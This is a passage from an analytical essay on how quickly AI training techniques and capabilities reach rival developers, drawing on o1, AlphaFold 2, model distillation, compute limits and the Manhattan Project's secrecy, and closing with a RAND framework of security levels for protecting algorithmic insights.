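The 4.3-month lag is how long a capable rival needed once it knew the technique could work and could try the product. The fourteen-month lag runs from when OpenAI had the idea to when an open-weight competitor had it working. Secrecy doesn't account for all of the first ten of those months, because OpenAI presumably spent much of that time turning an early result into a usable model. A rival who had stolen everything in November 2023 would have had to do the same work. The physicists at Los Alamos also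 needed considerable time to turn a bomb design into a bomb.

The 4.3 months may overstate how long the method took to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour, which it considers believable, that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until 24 February 2025, more than five months after o1. If the rumour is right, Anthropic took about two weeks to get the method working and another five months to release a product. A release date gives only an upper limit on the time a rival took to copy a technique, and the actual time can be much shorter.

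R1 may have taken longer to catch up with the full version of o1 than with the preview. OpenAI released the full version in December 2024, and it scored 142.8 on Epoch AI's index. An updated R1, released in May 2025, scored 142.2, close enough to count as a tie. By this measure, the capability lag could be as long as five or six months, though the January version of R1 may already have matched the full o1.

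### The reproduction of AlphaFold 2

Academics managed something similar with far less money. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind (then called DeepMind), predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences much better than any earlier system. Outsiders knew only the outline of its design, such as roughly what kind of network it was and that it went from sequence to structure in a single system. They did not know the detailed architecture, the measure of error used in training, or the tricks that had made the training work.

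A small academic team built RoseTTAFold from an outline of AlphaFold 2 within about seven months. On the proteins from the competition that made AlphaFold 2 famous, RoseTTAFold had an average accuracy score of 80.3 per cent, against 90.2 for the original. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, so limited resources, rather than missing knowledge, may explain some of the gap.

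DeepMind published its full method on 15 July 2021, the same day that RoseTTAFold appeared, so the case doesn't show how long the remaining ten points would have taken or how long the details would have stayed secret. It is still good evidence that an outline was enough to get most of the way to DeepMind's result in seven months.

AlphaFold 2 and o1 are atypical techniques because they were so impressive that every competitor could see at once that they were worth copying. Outsiders get no such signal from a method that makes training 5 per cent cheaper.

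### What insiders know

Another approach is to estimate how far ahead people inside the companies are. In the Redwood Research post, from May 2026, Buck compares having a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, to having a crystal ball that shows everything an outsider will know some number of months from now. Buck estimates that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed about two and a half months ahead, and the median view among the company staff Buck asked was similar.

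This is Buck's informed guess. He is unsure of it and would like someone to do a proper survey. He talks to company researchers all the time and hears a good deal of gossip, so the gap between the companies and an ordinary outsider must be larger than the gap between the companies and him.

More importantly, Buck's figure weighs information by how much it helps make AI safe, not by how long it stays secret. He thinks advances in algorithms have been the least important kind of information for that purpose, so one that saved a company a billion dollars might count for almost nothing. In his view, knowing how companies train their models to behave well has mattered more.

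The employee in this comparison also learns mainly what one company is doing, while the crystal ball would show upcoming news from all of them. Even if an employee knows about methods that outsiders will not learn for a year, ten weeks' advance notice of every other company's releases might be just as useful. An estimate of two and a half months is therefore compatible with individual techniques staying private for much longer.

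### Unreleased models and unnoticed techniques

All the measured lags start from the date the leader made something public. Companies often have a model for months before that. According to Buck, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (August 2025) cited a model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but that OpenAI would not release for months.

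Followers hold models back as well, so the correction is the difference between the two delays:

actual lag = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, 4.3 months after OpenAI released its own, but OpenAI had already had its method working for ten months before release. If DeepSeek had R1's method working two months before release (a figure assumed for illustration), the actual lag was a little over twelve months. The gap between release dates would equal the actual lag only if both companies had waited equally long to release.

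It is disputed whether holding times are getting longer. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep their best models to themselves as those models become more useful for AI research, since selling access would help competitors. Buck thinks that competition has recently pushed companies to release models sooner, and that OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. But Buck expects more secrecy if one company gains a large lead.

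Events in the spring of 2026 gave some support to both views. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general release, but it published the model's test results about a month after starting to use it internally, so outsiders knew about its lead even though most of them couldn't use it. According to CAISI, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on a test of building attacks from known flaws, the best generally available model in the comparison scored 41, and GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 21. Mythos Preview's lead over the best generally available model was almost half the size of its lead over GLM-5.2.

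Epoch AI's index has a related limitation. It includes only models with enough public test results, so it leaves out any model that a company never mentions.

Techniques can stay hidden even when the models that use them are on sale. Outsiders can measure how long a technique takes to spread only if they know it exists, so the record is biased towards techniques that spread fast. If rivals copied six of ten techniques after four months each, and the other four were still secret after eighteen months, anyone studying the six known cases would report an average lag of four months. The average for all ten would already be at least 9.6 months, and it would keep rising while the four stayed secret.

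Capability lags don't show how long techniques take to reach rivals. Buck notes that open-weight developers have probably relied a good deal on distillation, so they may be further behind in technique than their scores suggest.

Some hidden cases would lower the average, though. Google DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study showed how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the answer when it was published. Each company was keeping a secret that, for at least part of that time, gave it no lead over the others. Companies can also overestimate what their rivals know. Buck has heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about reasoning models, wrongly assumed that its competitors already knew how to make them.

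## Why AI lags run to months where weapons lags ran to years

Soviet intelligence had a description of the American plutonium bomb four years before Soviet factories had made the plutonium for a copy. AI researchers who hear of a new training technique can start testing it within days, because their company already has the chips. That difference explains much of why weapons lags ran to years and AI lags run to months, and the way AI techniques spread explains much of the rest. The table applies the simple lag model to two weapons and to an AI technique that rivals can easily notice, such as the one behind reasoning models.

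| Part of the lag | Soviet atomic bomb | China's J-20 | A visible AI technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start delay | A small project existed; the crash programme began two weeks after Hiroshima | About 13 years after the start of the F-22 programme | None |
| Learning time | From before Trinity until January 1949 | Together with building, about 13 years to the first flight | About two weeks for reasoning models at Anthropic, if the rumour is right |
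| Building time | About 48 months to obtain the plutonium | Included above | About three months for a full training run |
| Working-up time | Four weeks from finished core to test | Nearly seven years from first flight to service | Weeks to months of tests and corrections |

### Rivals who are already at work

Stalin had to decide to fund a bomb, and China had to decide to build a stealth fighter. Nobody at a rival AI company has to make a comparable decision when a new technique appears. Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with little compute, use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs. They can immediately move some of that compute to a promising idea.

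That only helps if they know the idea exists. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that outsiders easily notice some techniques and can't detect others. Anyone who tried o1 could tell that it worked through a problem before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no sign in the finished model. The start delay for such a trick lasts until somebody leaks the trick or another team discovers it.

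Rivals who know what to look for may have very little left to learn. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators that the secret behind an AI technique is often a few sentences long, or even one, and that researchers frequently carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Nobody could pass on the design of the F-35 in a casual conversation at a party, but experts at a RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak that way.

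Researchers who change jobs probably carry techniques between American companies more often than to China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Published research reaches everyone, including the leaders. If DeepSeek publishes a way to save compute, OpenAI can use it on many more chips than DeepSeek has.

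### Three months to build, and many chances to fail

Epoch AI uses three months as a round figure for a training run. A rival that learned every secret of a new model on the day of its release would still need about three months to produce its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. If the total lag is four to six months, only one to three months are left for learning, testing and mistakes.

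The lag can be shorter than three months because developers apply many techniques after pre-training, and a rival can add those to a model it already has. But some techniques change the design of the network itself, and a rival has to start a new training run to use them.

AI experiments are also quick. Livermore's bomb designers failed several times over two years before their first success. If a new method needs ten rounds of trial and correction, it takes five years at one round every six months, but only a month at one round every three days. An AI company can also run several experiments at once. A failed training run wastes money and chip time, but it doesn't use up scarce plutonium or wreck an aircraft.

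However, a small experiment can make a valuable idea look mediocre. According to Epoch AI, some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Checking an idea properly takes compute, and AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. A rival that learns which idea worked can skip some of these tests but evidently not most of them, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend so much on them.

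### Training on a rival's answers

No weapon offered its maker's rivals anything quite like distillation. Companies routinely use it on their own models. Toner gives the example of Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger ones. A developer can do the same with a competitor's model:

1. It collects questions or tasks in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming or advanced mathematics.
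2. It sends them to the stronger model, the *teacher*, usually through the paid service that ordinary customers use.
3. It discards wrong or badly written answers and edits the rest into a standard format.
4. It trains its own model, the *student*, on the questions and answers. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights so that its answers become more like the teacher's.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes an early case of training a Chinese model on a US model's answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model from Alibaba. Their paper appeared in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the preview of o1.

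The Soviet engineers who bought Rolls-Royce's Nene jet engine could measure its turbine blades, but they still had to learn how to cast them. A rival AI developer, however, can train its own model on a teacher model's outputs and catch up in capability without learning the technique used to build the teacher.

Epoch AI's best guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The saving depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1, the resulting models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the saving was a factor of hundreds or more. In a broader comparison, the open model Olmo 3 beat similar-sized open models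 on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case.

Small distilled models lose a good deal of their teacher's ability. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On MATH, the smallest student still scored 83.9 per cent, against 97.3 for R1. A developer could therefore choose benchmarks that make a small distilled model look much closer to its teacher than it is.

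Distillation also can't easily replace reinforcement learning. Developers who want a model that reasons well across many kinds of task still have to let it learn from its own attempts, which takes compute and carefully built practice tasks. The leader can also keep its strongest models from the public so that rivals can't distil them.

### How much of the catching up is distillation

In September 2026 three American security agencies said distillation was the "critical core" of AI development at six Chinese companies. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. It said distillation had shortened the companies' development times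 and cut their costs.

Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of distillation. Anthropic alone had reported more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts belonging to three Chinese companies. But Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies could follow so closely, and that other factors mattered at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese engineers and other ways of obtaining American secrets.

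The agencies argue partly from the amount of data taken, which is weak evidence of how much the data helped. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. These quantities make it plausible that distillation improved the models a good deal, but they don't show that it was the core of their development.

Model release dates weaken the advisory's case about DeepSeek. The advisory lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 five weeks before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about seven months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Some data from those two models may have gone into later versions, but it cannot explain the original R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither was a reasoning model, and the list omits o1, the model R1 was catching up with.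 The agencies' public evidence doesn't explain the best-documented short lag in AI.

The accusation against Moonshot fits the dates better. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers and trained on them within those 37 days. That would have been far too late to influence the design of such a large model, but early enough to improve its post-training.

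China rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the country's AI development came from its own technological strength (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, but it spent most of its statement defending distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

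The ministry had already made the point about American companies in July, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The point has some merit, since *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But using a model that its developer has put online for everyone is different from evading a company's restrictions to collect answers from a closed one.

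Better evidence came in November 2026, after American companies had improved at blocking distillation. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the blocking was part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5. If distillation had been unimportant, blocking it should have caused no delay. But until new chip restrictions put the date in doubt, Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so it expected the blocking and other problems to delay the model by a month or two. That same week it released GLM-5.4, based on a model it already had, and said a new design let it perform as well as models three or four times its size. The account rests on anonymous sources and Z.ai's own claims, but it fits Toner's view better than the agencies', since it describes a company that was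 slowed but not stopped by losing access to American models' answers.

### How much AI skill is tacit

Britain's bomb designers knew how the Nagasaki bomb worked but could not find a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. AI developers rarely face problems of that kind, because most of what they make is software. A training program won't run unless it specifies every step, including the kind a blueprint can leave out because every machinist knows it. Someone who copies the program also copies thousands of decisions about settings, including those whose reasons nobody wrote down.

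The judgement behind the program is harder to copy. Experienced researchers have a feel for which ideas are worth a large experiment, when a strange result is a bug, and how to rescue a failing training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that one training recipe can exist at once as code, internal documents and knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief who got only the code could repeat the run but might not know how to adapt it to different data or fewer chips.

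In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared how efficiently different models turn training compute into test scores. Even after they allowed for the developer and the release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If a company's skill were a recipe it could simply reapply, its models should be more alike. But some of the variation must come from developers building models for different purposes, so it is only an indirect sign of tacit skill.

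The quick reproductions of o1 and AlphaFold 2 suggest that the need for tacit skill delays a capable rival by months rather than years. The rivals were already experts, but as far as anyone knows, they worked without the people who made the originals.

AI assistants are also taking over some of the craft. To run an experiment efficiently, a company needs well-written *kernels*, the low-level programs that make a chip calculate quickly, and few programmers write them well. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5, the best closed model, at this work in July 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3, so a laboratory can now get much of this skill without hiring specialists. Something similar happened in biology when manufacturers built PCR machines that automated work that had depended on a technician's "golden hands".

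But AI assistants may help the leading companies more than those behind them, because the leaders have the strongest models, sometimes before anyone else, and more chips to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. So assistants could make any particular skill easier to acquire and still lengthen the overall lag.

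### Comparing like with like

Comparing a weapon with an AI technique exaggerates how different the two fields are, because the weapon needed an idea, skill and an industry, while the technique needs mostly the first two. Nuclear ideas sometimes crossed borders quickly too. Los Alamos turned to implosion in earnest in the summer of 1944, and Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description less than a year later. OpenAI's reasoning technique took at least fourteen months to get from its discovery to a working model at DeepSeek. Moscow had only a description, whereas DeepSeek had a finished product, but the bomb design didn't spread slowly.

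The idea behind the hydrogen bomb took three years to appear in the Soviet Union, although it was probably as easy to explain as most AI techniques. Soviet physicists could not buy an American hydrogen bomb and test it, and the Americans who understood it could not leave for a better-paid job at a Soviet laboratory. Being easy to explain is only part of why AI techniques spread quickly. Companies also sell products that use them and hire from one another.

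Some of what AI needs, however, is as hard to copy as a jet engine. Toner says that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The Soviet navy had the same problem when it learned how to make quiet propellers but lacked the milling machines. In April, Epoch AI doubted that Chinese developers would narrow the gap with American ones much within two or three years, citing export controls and the difficulty of expanding China's own chip production.

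Chinese AI companies have avoided most of that delay by buying or renting foreign chips, much as China's first J-20s flew on imported engines. Their lag of four to six months therefore depends on access to hardware they couldn't get at home. If they had to wait for Chinese factories to supply comparable chips in similar numbers, the lag would be much closer to those for engines.

### Compute as the bottleneck

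How much this matters depends on how far compute, rather than technique, decides which models are best. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the two with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they took its score *y* on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and its training compute *c*, and fitted the equation

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* log *c* + period + company + remainder.

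The period term captures progress that everyone shares, the company term captures whatever makes one developer's models consistently better for their compute, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. The left-hand side is the log odds of a correct answer, which accounts for scores being capped at 100 per cent.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times more compute raises a model's score from 50 to about 69 per cent. Shared progress in methods between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as 7.5 times more compute, which would raise a score of 50 to about 67. But the compute behind the top-scoring models grew by a factor of roughly 5,000, which would raise that score to 95. They therefore attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance differences at the frontier to compute.

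Compute explains less of the difference between models away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and among smaller models some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Technique seems to matter most for building a good model cheaply, and compute for building the best one.

The result for the frontier deserves some caution. The sample ends six months after o1 came out, so it covers very little of the period in which post-training became more important. The compute figures count only the final training of each model and leave out the experiments that produced its methods. Companies with the most chips also tend to hire the best researchers, and a regression can't fully separate the two, so some of the effect attributed to compute may come from the researchers' skill.

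Even so, a follower with a tenth of the compute ought to be well behind, and many followers have less than that. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The lag is still short because the frontier moves so fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the growth in training compute at about fivefold a year and the gain from better algorithms at about threefold, which together make the leaders' *effective compute* grow about fifteenfold a year. The lag that a shortage of compute causes is then

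lag in years = log(shortage) ÷ log(annual growth).

With a tenfold shortage and fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, the lag is about ten months. If distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective, the lag falls to a little over five months, close to what researchers measure. The agreement is partly luck, since the growth rates are rough and companies also use compute to serve customers. But fast growth explains why the lag is so short. If effective compute only doubled each year, the same tenfold shortage would put the follower more than three years behind.

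A new American rule may soon test how much compute matters. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to use advanced American chips in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The rule also requires licences to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with exceptions for some American-owned customers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from remotely using chips they may not import, and mentions data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

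Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely, The Business Times reports. That would lengthen its lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose Moonshot is five months behind on the day of a release. With six months between releases, it is eleven months behind just before the next one and eight on average. With twelve months between releases, it is eleven months behind on average. In practice, each model would probably also start further behind.

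These are a company's expectations about a rule only a few weeks old. The government may grant licences, and Chinese companies may find other ways to get chips, including smuggling. Groves thought he had cornered the world's uranium, and then Soviet search parties found ore in Germany. But it would be harder for China to build up a chip industry, one of the most difficult in the world, than it was for the Soviets to find a deposit that nobody had noticed.

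### Four months is about one doubling

A lag of a given length also matters more when progress is faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this *time horizon* was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks, so a follower four months behind is about 1.1 doublings behind. The table shows what some of the measured lags would mean if the leading model had a time horizon of 24 hours.

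| Lag | Doublings behind | Length of task the follower can manage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 | 11 hours |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 7.6 hours |
| 10 months | 2.8 | 3.5 hours |

If the lag stays at four months, the follower can always handle tasks a little under half as long as the leader can. But the difference in hours would grow from 13 now to about 130 after another year at the same pace.

Some weapons lags were much shorter when measured by progress rather than years. When China's J-20 entered service, twelve years after the F-22, the F-22 was still the best American fighter of its type, and the United States had stopped building it six years earlier. China was therefore at most one generation behind. By contrast, the American nuclear stockpile doubled about every nine months between 1946 and 1948. At that pace, it would double more than five times during the four-year Soviet lag, though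 the bombs themselves changed much less.

Doublings in different fields aren't really comparable. Having twice as many bombs is a different kind of advantage from having a model that can handle tasks twice as long, and a model that can handle an 11-hour programming task may be all that an attacker or a business needs. But the comparison shows that a four-month lag in AI can matter more than a lag of several years in a field where the leader has stopped advancing.

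For anyone worried about a particular dangerous ability, the useful measure is how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. The usual figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two gaps are equal if both sides advance at the same steady pace, but the forward-looking gap is longer when the leader has just made a large jump or is improving faster. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the frontier on the backward-looking measure, but projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until almost nine months after its announcement. At METR's rate, that is nearly two and a half doublings.

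## What it takes to keep a technique secret

A company or government that is ahead can try to stay ahead by guarding its techniques. The Manhattan Project tried this on an unprecedented scale. Its security hid the bomb from Germany, Japan and almost all of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union.

### The Manhattan Project's security system

Physicists began keeping atomic secrets before the Army did. In 1939 refugee scientists in the United States proposed that their colleagues stop publishing on uranium fission, and by mid-1940 most had agreed. They withheld, among other results, an accurate measurement of how readily carbon captures neutrons. German physicists had measured this wrongly and stopped seriously considering graphite for their reactors, while the Americans used it in theirs. Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a guide for officials who decide what to keep secret,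 argues that German research would probably have gone much better with the correct figure. If so, withholding that measurement was among the most valuable things American secrecy achieved in the war.

The Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and relied on *compartments*, which limit each person to part of the secret. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees were given only the information their jobs required, and they worked in small teams that could not discuss one another's work. Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that no supplier could easily guess what the materials were for. Laboratories needed written permission to compare results. An agreement of June 1943 named the people at Chicago and Los Alamos who could exchange information, and barred them from discussing production reactors,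 weapons or timetables.

The Army also isolated the work by creating Los Alamos, because it feared that secrets would leak from universities, according to Wellerstein in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Censors read the residents' mail, and every worker on the project, including the construction crews, signed a pledge of silence, according to the Nuclear Museum. In 1943, the government asked newspaper editors to avoid a list of subjects, according to Gizmodo. Security officers checked the backgrounds of staff and watched those they suspected. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that one agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years.

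Most of the leaks that investigators found in the atomic bomb project were careless. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's official history for that number, and the history also counted about 100 suspected cases of espionage. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who talked too freely usually got a reprimand and a warning.

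### Why it failed against the Soviet Union

Groves particularly wanted to hide the project from Congress, which might have cut off its enormous budget or investigated him after the war. He later told Congress that his security system had mainly aimed to prevent leaks and indiscretions, rather than to find disloyal staff. Such a system works well when the staff want to keep the secret.

Nearly everyone on the Manhattan Project wanted to keep its work secret from Germany, and many of the best physicists were refugees from the Nazis or their allies. The project's investigators found no Axis spying. *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)* (Stewart, 2023), an Army history, credits the investigators with keeping Germany and Japan unaware of the project until the bombs fell. The investigators also thought they had stopped Soviet spying. Aftergood quotes a page of the official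 history, written in 1944, which says that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. But by the end of that year Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, were working at Los Alamos.

Many talented scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, an advantage Germany lacked. The most important Soviet spies acted from conviction, so investigators could not find them by looking for people in debt. Known Soviet spies were also rare, making up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's staff, or fewer than 130 people.

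Stricter vetting would have deprived the project of people it needed. In June 1943 an Army investigator, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance the next month anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". This probably sped up the bomb. But officials who weigh each person's risk against their usefulness will be most lenient with the people who know most.

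Responsibility for catching spies was also split between the FBI and military intelligence, which didn't get on. In early 1944 the Army moved its domestic counterintelligence work to regional commands, and Groves had to bring the atomic unit into his own organisation to keep control of it. That April the FBI discovered a Soviet agent with contacts in the Chicago laboratory, but he had already passed on considerable technical information. Investigators broke up one spy ring at Berkeley in 1943 and found another leak there within a year. They learned of the Los Alamos spies only after the war.

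Dividing the work into compartments did little to stop those spies, because the parts of the secret came together at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer's rules for the laboratory were a compromise between free discussion and the strict separation Groves wanted. Somebody on a project has to understand how the parts fit together, and a rival learns most by recruiting that person.

### How long a secret lasts

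A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, thought that classified technical information was unlikely to stay secret for five years. It thought it more reasonable to expect rivals to learn the information "in periods as short as one year", whether through spying, leaks or their own research. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and Edward Teller was a member.

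Elsewhere in the same report, the task force was more optimistic. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but said nobody should rely on more than one year for vital information. The one-year figure is better read as a cautious planning assumption than as the typical life of a secret. If secrets leaked at a constant rate and lasted five years on average, 82 per cent would survive the first year and 37 per cent would survive all five.

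The task force offered examples rather than data, and one of them is weak. It said American and Soviet secrecy did not long delay Britain and China in developing hydrogen bombs, but Britain tested its bomb five years after the United States, and China more than fourteen years after.

Quist's *Security Classification of Information* compares the task force's estimate with other opinions. The military writer Hanson Baldwin thought history showed that no military secret could be kept for long. Vannevar Bush disagreed, citing the American method of detecting submarines with pulses of sound, which stayed secret for years and proved valuable in the war. John Foster, who had directed Pentagon research, said in 1974 that no formula could give the right number of years. The nuclear cases support Foster. A detailed description of the implosion bomb reached Moscow before the first test, but the working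 principle of the hydrogen bomb did not appear there for three years.

Quist thinks one factor, the number of people who know the secret, is partly predictable. In his model, the chance of a leak rises in proportion to that number, but the chance of a leak through an overheard conversation rises with its square, because more people means more pairs who might talk. Twenty people form 190 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. Quist suspects that colleagues talking about work outside secure places are a major source of leaks.

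Suppose one employee in a thousand would pass secrets to a rival, which is about the upper limit for the Manhattan Project. A random group of 50 has a 5 per cent chance of including such a person, and a group of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Spies are not spread across groups at random, but the calculation shows why security officers try to limit secrets to people who need to know them.

Even a perfectly kept secret loses its value once a rival makes the same discovery independently. The task force therefore advised leaving most research open and classifying detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. Secrecy adds little protection when a technique is already hard to pass on, as is much of the skill in making jet engines. It matters more for a trick that someone can explain in a sentence, such as wearing gloves to assemble a centrifuge, and many AI techniques are closer to this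 kind.

### Guarding an AI technique

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a RAND framework for protecting training techniques, which they call *algorithmic insights*. RAND had already published one for model weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't confine an insight that way because its researchers remember it.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useless until someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers applies it. They can then use the insight in every model they build afterwards.

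Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify four properties that affect how hard an insight is to guard:

- **Size.** A thief can memorise a short idea but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** A few researchers can keep a discovery to themselves until engineers across the company need it to do their jobs.
- **Medium.** An insight on paper, in software or in someone's memory is open to different kinds of theft.
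- **Observability.** Internal security can't hide a method that shows in the finished product, as it did with reasoning models.

How much protection an insight deserves also depends on its *shelf life*, or how long it stays valuable. A rival may discover the same thing, or a better method may make it obsolete. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume its best ideas will be too complicated to steal.

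The framework has five security levels. Each includes the measures below it and should stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic computer security, mostly the same as for weights |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; security training; exit procedures for departing staff |
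| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with access lists; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A state agency using 100 specialists for a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption for each compartment; two people to approve the most sensitive access; shielded rooms; limits on travel and remote work |
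| 5 | A top state agency using 1,000 specialists for years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings; government-style clearances; staff confined to one top compartment; no remote work |

Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and many AI companies may already meet them. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works, take years to prepare and probably require government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that one could plausibly claim level 5 would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

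Compartments provide most of the protection from level 2 upwards. The report illustrates this with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the training team sends her a summary that answers her question. At level 3, the summary leaves out the recipe's techniques and goes through a channel that records the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve it, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and staff carry the summary between buildings under guard. With compartments, someone who recruits Dr Chen gets only a summary instead of the whole recipe.

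The framework rests on expert judgement. RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended and ten contributed to remotely, and followed it with interviews. The experts judged which kinds of attack each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would help. Most were security specialists and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was better placed to judge whether a measure would stop a spy than how much it would slow a research team. Nobody has tested the framework's levels against real attackers, and the report doesn't estimate how many months of protection any of them would provide.

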